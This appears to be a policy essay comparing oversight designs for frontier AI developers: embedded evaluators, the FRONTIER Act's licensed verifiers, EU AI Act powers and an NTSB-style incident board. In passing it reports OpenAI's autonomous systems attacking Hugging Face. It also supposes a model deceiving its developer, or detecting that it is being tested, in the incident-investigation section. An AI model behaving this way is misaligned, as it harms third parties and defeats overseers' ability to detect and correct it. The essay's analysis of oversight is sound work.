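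METR's published reviews are good evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to criticise. Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its reviews of the August report. But the reviews don't resolve the point about authority, because METR still needs Anthropic's permission even if it can do without its money. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had influenced the design of its pilot, which included a "silent exit option" for participating companies. Transluce has a similar problem. It hopes for broader access at OpenAI in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second.

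An open letter from a coalition of evaluators tries to limit this dependence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It demands that:

1. evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on their findings
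2. each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them disclose their disagreements
3. evaluators can reach the company's board directly and publish their findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests such as security and privacy
4. companies can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding
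5. evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who assess comparable risks, including private conversations with staff.

METR belongs to the coalition, and Transluce's chief executive signed the letter, so some of those making the demands have an interest in more embedded evaluation. Their conditions are still sensible. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes fairly close to meeting them on access. OpenAI does better on the variety of evaluators, with four organisations starting at about the same time, but its limits on conversations and on results about internal models are hard to reconcile with the letter. One gap in the letter is that its ban on retaliation covers evaluators but does not mention the employees who talk to them.

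Apollo puts most weight on a more modest demand it calls "meta-transparency". The evaluator must be free to explain publicly what it could not see and how this limited its conclusions. OpenAI accepted this, and Anthropic has accepted something similar. Meta-transparency doesn't reveal hidden evidence, but it makes an evaluator much less useful as liability cover, because a company can't easily cite a report as proof of safety if the report lists what the company withheld.

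OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, one of seven principles that Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay is normal practice for a security hole, but harder to justify for a finding that the company's safety tests don't work, because employees may be relying on those tests in the meantime.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI |
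|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Strong for METR, with a few set exclusions | Partial: selected models, records and staff |
| Legal power to compel | None | None |
| Tips from employees | Partial: staff encouraged to talk | Weak: pre-approved staff, and OpenAI must confirm most of what they say |
| Protection from removal | Weak: access is voluntary | Weak: short pilots, with further access at OpenAI's discretion |
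| Choice of evaluator | Weak: company chooses | Weak: company chooses, and vets Transluce's individual staff |
| Funding | Partial: METR has its own money, but Anthropic pays Accenture | Partial: Transluce takes no fee |
| Protection from blame | Weak: no equivalent of the NTSB's legal shield | Weak: no equivalent of the NTSB's legal shield |
| Publication | Partial: no veto over METR, but the final say on redactions | Partial: public reports, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
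| Duty to answer findings | Weak: voluntary | Weak: voluntary |

*Ratings of the terms in force or announced by early December 2026.*

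## Proposed AI oversight laws measured against these features

METR and the other evaluators now working inside AI companies can stay only as long as the companies allow it. A law could make outside assessment compulsory, specify what the assessor may see and require the company to respond. The most detailed American attempt at such a law is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with four co-sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

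### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sorts developers by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. It must also hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows the plan.

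A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses. The annual auditor checks whether the company kept its own rules, while the IVO has the harder job of judging whether those rules and the company's practices are good enough. American regulators inspect institutional review boards for compliance but have never measured whether the boards protect people, so the bill is right to require both.

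The procedure runs as follows:

1. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same moment.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about each recommendation, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its response, including the IVO's opinion of it, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.
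4. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must send a supplementary report within seven days.
5. If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

Simultaneous delivery is a good rule because the developer can't bargain over a draft that the government already has. The 72-hour limit is weaker than it sounds because it starts only when the IVO reaches its determination. A nervous IVO can delay its report by continuing to deliberate.

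The bill gives IVOs much more access than any evaluator has today. The developer must give the IVO access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else it reasonably needs, and may impose only narrow security rules. The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in the report, which would turn the "meta-transparency" that Apollo Research negotiated with OpenAI into a legal duty.

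An IVO still can't issue a subpoena. If a developer refuses, the IVO can refer the matter to the attorney general, who may seek a court order and a penalty of up to $1 million a day. That penalty would be significant for a company just over the revenue threshold, which averages about $4.6 million a day in revenue, but might not be for a much larger company. The IVO also has no right to records held by outsiders, such as a cloud company that hosts the model.

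The clause that lists finable violations omits subsection (l), which requires developers to keep the unredacted reports and supporting material for five years, and subsection (n), which lets the government see them. It does include subsection (k), which only lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and imposes no duty on developers, so this looks like a lettering error. As written, a developer that destroyed the supporting material could face a court order but not a fine under this clause.

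### A verifier that the developer picks

The bill says a very large developer "shall retain" an IVO, so the developer chooses its own overseer from the licensed ones. Nothing in the section fixes the IVO's term or stops the developer from replacing it after a harsh report. Factories in Gujarat also chose from a list of certified auditors, and those auditors falsified their readings.

The drafters were aware of the danger, and the bill requires an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry before it gets a licence, although the industry's fees will presumably fund it. The bill leaves most of the detail to later rules on conflicts of interest. It is stricter about the annual audit, which is less important. There it bars the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result, but the IVO section contains neither rule.

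The main protection is the threat to the licence. The government must revoke it if models that the IVO verified turn out not to be adequately safe, unless the IVO had reported the failure and recommended an adequate remedy. Suppose an IVO has found a serious weakness and is wondering whether to soften its report. Let V be the value of the contract, *s* the chance that a harsh report would lose it, L the value of the licence and *r* the chance that softening the report would cost the IVO that licence. Honesty pays if

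*r*L > *s*V

If the contract is worth $10 million, the chance of losing it is 50%, and the licence is worth $40 million, *r* has to be above 12.5%. It is unlikely to be that high if nobody repeats the work. Many assessors would be honest even if it lost them money, but an arrangement shouldn't depend on that.

The bill contains a way to raise *r*. It allows, but doesn't require, the government to order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, much as engineering colleges repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat. An official could copy an important part of that experiment without new legislation by ordering these checks at random.

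Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomes the prospect of a competitive market of verifiers. Competition should bring in more expertise, but its effect on rigour depends on what developers want, and a developer that mainly needs a passing report will look for a lenient verifier. Very few companies are large enough to need a verifier, so losing one client could ruin a small one. The bill asks GAO to report every year on the size of the market and the verifiers' independence, which might expose the problem after a few years.

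### A standard that leaves room for leniency

An IVO has to decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is sensible in principle, since a rule against any risk would ban useful models. But the IVO must then estimate both the chance of a disaster that has never happened and the value of a technology whose uses keep changing.

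Two honest experts could differ by a factor of a hundred on either estimate. A lenient IVO could therefore pass a developer by being optimistic about the benefits, without writing anything false. A regulator can check a pollution reading by repeating it, but would find it hard to prove that such a judgement was wrong.

The bill could also miss dangerous models. It covers only those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the government may raise this threshold by regulation, but only Congress could lower it. The drafters wanted the threshold to account for more efficient training methods, but greater efficiency lets developers build a dangerous model with less computing power, which would be a reason to lower the threshold.

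### An office that could stop the system from starting

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and license the IVOs. The critical essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the commerce secretary would appoint this official without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. The essay attributes this to a drafting quirk, because an earlier version gave the job to the director of an existing office. The secretary could also dismiss the official at will.

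Delay is a serious risk under the FRONTIER Act. The under secretary would have 180 days to issue three sets of rules (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Very large developers would have to retain an IVO starting one year after the first IVO with spare capacity was licensed, and the first report could take another six months. Even if everyone met the deadlines and the first licence was issued with the rules, the government might wait about two years for a report. If the under secretary licensed nobody, the duty to retain an IVO would never take effect.

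A hostile administration could also ignore the reports. An inspector general's serious findings go to Congress, but the full IVO reports would go to the executive branch, and the bill exempts them from freedom of information requests. Congress would get GAO's study of the market and an annual summary of safety incidents with the companies' names removed. Sending the full reports to the relevant congressional committees would be a simple improvement.

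The opposite fear is that an administration would use the law too eagerly. Under section 8, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. A provisional order could last 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A secretary with a grudge could therefore badly damage a company before any judge looked at the evidence.

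The bill includes some safeguards against political misuse. The secretary must tell Congress about each order within three days, offer a hearing and prove the case there. Section 8 would also become the only lawful way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on these grounds. At present an administration can pressure a company informally and leave no record, so the section might reduce political misuse overall. Quick judicial review of provisional orders would make it safer still.

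### State laws, whistleblowers and the courts

Section 9 would stop states from imposing new disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The sponsors' summary lists laws in California, New York and Illinois among those the bill would override, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. States could still protect children, set rules for their own use of AI and apply general laws on subjects such as fraud.

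In exchange, state attorneys general could sign up to receive reports and could sue developers themselves. This is a valuable safeguard against a passive federal government, but the under secretary has to write the rules for signing up, and a federal lawsuit would block or suspend a state's case over the same violations.

The bill is weakest on tips. *Congress moves at tech pace* praises the whistleblower protections in the sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act, and criticizes the July bill for dropping them all. Any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a safety incident to the under secretary, but the bill would not protect an employee's job if her employer found out. Section 9 could leave employees with even less protection if courts decided that it displaced the whistleblower protections in state AI laws.

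An IVO would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. It could be sued over a death or serious injury only for wilful misconduct, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of that. Without some immunity, few organisations would risk assessing a technology that might cause billions of dollars of damage. But the immunity would also remove the threat of negligence claims, leaving the risk of losing its licence as an IVO's main incentive to assess models carefully.

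Developers get no such immunity, and compliance gives them no safe harbour. But the bill doesn't say how courts may use an IVO's report. Although an airline can't use an NTSB report to show a jury that it was careful, a developer could use a favourable IVO report that way, just as employers cite their complaints procedures.

A state might fill the gap with a law that helps developers. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have given developers certified by private bodies an advantage in defending injury lawsuits. Section 9 bars states only from imposing obligations on developers, so it would probably still let them pass such a law. States could then protect a developer from lawsuits while having less power to discover whether its model was dangerous. Congress could prevent this by copying the NTSB rule and keeping the IVO's conclusions, but not the underlying evidence, out of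 damages suits.

### Prospects

By September 2026 the bill had not advanced beyond two House committees. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19 and promised the full text later, so the revision may remove some of these flaws. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that legislators had no consensus in September and that the president opposed regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects more enthusiasm for strict rules in the next Congress. But he notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto, and he sees this as a chance to pass lighter rules.

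People who work on auditing are more positive about the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, had doubts about the June draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, she called its successor the strongest AI safety proposal so far, though she still wanted changes.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic's June 2026 framework for legislation would have evaluators publish their own reviews, whereas the FRONTIER Act leaves publication to the developer. A developer that publishes the report controls the summary, the timing and the first draft of the redactions, even if an official can later object to them. Anthropic also lists pooled funding and random assignment of evaluators as options, and says that compliance should not give a developer safe harbour.

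This design is better than the FRONTIER Act's on the points where the evidence is strongest. It is also stricter than Anthropic's current practice, since the company chooses its own evaluators and pays one of them directly. But random assignment is only an option in the framework, so legislators could easily drop it, and developers have more reason to resist it than any other part. Without it, developers would again choose their own verifiers. Anthropic would also have an interest in the resulting rules, because a company that already works with outside evaluators can meet them more cheaply than a newcomer.

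OpenAI puts more weight on government testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the blueprint that the company published on June 2. The blueprint would write recent state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law and then override the states. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office.

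A day earlier, the White House had issued an executive order on AI security, asking developers to voluntarily submit models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

Government testing would be a good addition to an IVO's work but couldn't adequately replace it. Government testers don't need the developer's fee, which removes the worst problem with IVOs, and they can see classified information about weapons that a private assessor can't. But a test only shows how a model behaves during the test. Officials would need records and interviews to find out whether managers ignored a warning, whether the company uses a riskier model internally or whether staff have switched off a safeguard to save time. A testing office within a department whose head wants American companies to win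 may be reluctant to ask for those records and interviews.

If a law made companies wait for the test before releasing a model, a short-staffed office would also delay releases. Those delays would probably lead to pressure to approve models quickly rather than to more hiring.

### European powers of investigation

The European Union already has the compulsory powers that American legislators are debating. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model itself, with access that may extend to the source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover,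 the maximum is $1.5 billion. The FRONTIER Act could cost a developer $1 million a day for refusing an IVO access, which would take more than four years to reach that amount.

The European threshold is also more flexible. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can change that number as training becomes more efficient, and can designate models below it as posing systemic risk.

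A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office but has much less power than the Office. It can send a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, and it can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf. The Commission may decline to act on the alert or to make the request. The panel's members have the expertise to recognise a problem but depend on the Commission to get the evidence, as the Cyber Safety Review Board depended on the companies it studied.

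The Commission also has wide discretion at the start of an inquiry. It normally evaluates a model only when documents have proved insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk. The law does not require it to examine each major developer every six months. It must also consider trade and industrial policy, and fining an American company could provoke the US government. Requiring the Commission to publish its reasons for rejecting an alert would make the panel harder to ignore and create almost no extra work.

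### A commission, or standards and auditors

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, has proposed an AI commission. A permanent public commission could build expertise, hear from several sides and explain its decisions. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, Congress may have to choose between a commission that can enforce rules and one whose members are protected from dismissal. Alternatively, Congress could create two bodies and protect only the members of the one that investigates.

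Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing rather than an agency. Accounting offers a model, since a separate private body writes the standards that accountants follow. The idea has several advantages for AI. Assessors still lack agreed methods, and specialists could revise a technical standard faster than an agency could rewrite a regulation. A body outside the government would also be harder for an administration to turn against its enemies.

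But a standard helps only if the auditor wants to apply it, as the false readings in Gujarat showed. Company engineers are likely to dominate a committee on AI standards too, because few other people understand the systems. The industry would then capture oversight at an earlier stage, by writing the standards rather than choosing the auditors. Gadinis's approach looks most promising when combined with assigned auditors and a public authority that repeats some of their work.

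### Whether AI incidents suit an accident board

Senator Markey's bill proposes a board modelled on the NTSB that would investigate hacks by AI agents without assigning legal blame. Accident boards work well partly because crashes are visible, discrete and recorded. AI incidents don't always meet these conditions.

Some AI incidents are easy to see. When OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, the victim was another company, which had good reason to complain. If a model deceives its own developer during internal work, the developer may be the only one in a position to notice, and it might not recognise what happened. The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring developers to report such deception within 72 hours if it materially increases catastrophic risk. They would also have to report stolen models and loss of control within that time. But the bill does not assign anyone to investigate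 these reports as the NTSB investigates crashes.

Many AI harms also have no clear beginning or end, unlike an attack by an agent. A model that gives slightly biased medical advice to millions of people may never produce an event recognizable as an accident. Inspectors or researchers who look for patterns would be better at finding that kind of harm than a team that waits for someone to report an accident.

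The record is potentially much better than an aircraft's, if the developer keeps it. An investigator would need at least:

- the exact version of the model, with its settings and instructions
- the full sequence of inputs, outputs and written reasoning
- every action the system took through other software, with times and permissions
- the alerts that monitoring systems raised, and what staff did about them
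- the training and test records that might explain the behaviour.

The FRONTIER Act requires companies to keep assessment reports and supporting material, but not operating logs. A board would therefore need to write its own rule, before the first incident, for preserving logs while protecting customers' private data. This wouldn't help with models that people download and run on their own computers, because no company keeps a log of that use.

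Unlike crash investigators, AI investigators could try to reproduce an incident by running the same model again. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand runs under the same conditions, investigators would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again, because 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. That is feasible for a short task, but expensive for one that takes an agent several days. Reruns could also mislead if the model detected that it was being tested or if the websites it had used had changed. Still, investigators could change one instruction at a time to learn which one mattered. They would need direct access to the model, which the company might have withdrawn by then, so the law should require developers to keep a copy of any model involved in a serious incident.

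An AI board would be worth having to investigate attacks, thefts and other sudden events. It would need subpoena power, because the most useful logs belong to the companies its findings might embarrass. It would also need enough engineers of its own to interpret the evidence without relying on those companies.

### The scores and the weakest steps

The table scores three designs based on statutory text. The board's scores use the NTSB's provisions in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, on the assumption that Congress would copy them.

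| Feature | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act | Board copied from the NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Strong: unredacted records, staff and systems (§ 5(e)) | Strong: documents and the model, including source code (Arts. 91–92) | Strong: records and inspections (§ 1134) |
| Legal power to compel | Partial: no subpoena, but lawsuits and daily penalties (§ 5(p)) | Strong against developers: large fines (Art. 101) | Strong: subpoenas for witnesses and evidence (§ 1113) |
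| Tips from employees | Weak: confidential channel without job protection (§ 4(g)) | Strong: EU whistleblower law applies (Art. 87) | Weak: Congress would have to add protection |
| Protection from removal | Weak: no fixed term for the IVO (§ 5(b)) | Partial: companies can't remove the Commission, which selects the panel (Art. 68) | Doubtful: for-cause rule (§ 1111) may not survive |
| Choice of overseer | Weak: developer picks from licensed IVOs (§ 5(b)) | Strong: Commission investigates or appoints experts (Art. 92) | Strong: president and Senate (§ 1111) |
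| Funding | Weak: probably the developer's fees, with conflict rules to follow (§ 3(c)) | Partial: public money, with no guaranteed amount | Partial: Congress decides (§ 1118) |
| Protection from blame | Weak: shields the IVO, not people who admit mistakes (§ 5(q)) | Weak: findings can lead to fines (Art. 101) | Partial: report stays out of damages suits (§ 1154) |
| Publication | Partial: developer publishes a redacted copy (§ 5(j) and (m)) | Weak: confidentiality rules, and no general duty to publish evaluations (Art. 78) | Strong: public reports (§ 1131) |
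| Duty to answer | Strong: written response within 30 days (§ 5(g)) | Strong: Commission can require changes (Art. 93) | Partial: binds only the transport secretary (§ 1135) |

*The FRONTIER Act column refers to the July 2026 text.*

The FRONTIER Act's weakest step in detecting problems is recognising them. Once the system is running, IVOs must look twice a year and can see almost everything, and their full reports reach the government unedited. But the standard they apply is vague, so an IVO that wants to keep its client can be lenient without concealing or falsifying anything. More access would do little about that. Random assignment and repeat assessments would do much more. Anthropic's framework presents these only as options, which understates their importance. If legislators dropped them, Anthropic's version would have the same weakness.

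In Europe, the problem comes earlier, when the Commission decides whether to investigate. It has the powers to do so and no client to please, but it can choose not to use those powers, and outsiders may never learn that it decided against an inquiry. A commission like Sunstein's could have the same problem if its members expected the president to dismiss them for an unwelcome investigation.

An incident board would also be weak at the first step, but for a different reason: it has to wait until something goes wrong in public or a company reports a problem. The government testing that OpenAI emphasizes would be weak at obtaining evidence, because the testers would have access to the model but might know little about the company that runs it.

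These bodies could partly make up for one another's weaknesses. An IVO could look inside the company routinely, a public testing office could repeat some of the IVO's work, and a board could investigate problems both had missed. The board's reports would give the under secretary a measure of failure that no verifier controls, which could help in deciding which IVOs should lose their licences. The three bodies would still share a weakness if one cabinet secretary appointed their leaders, so at least one of them should report in full to Congress.
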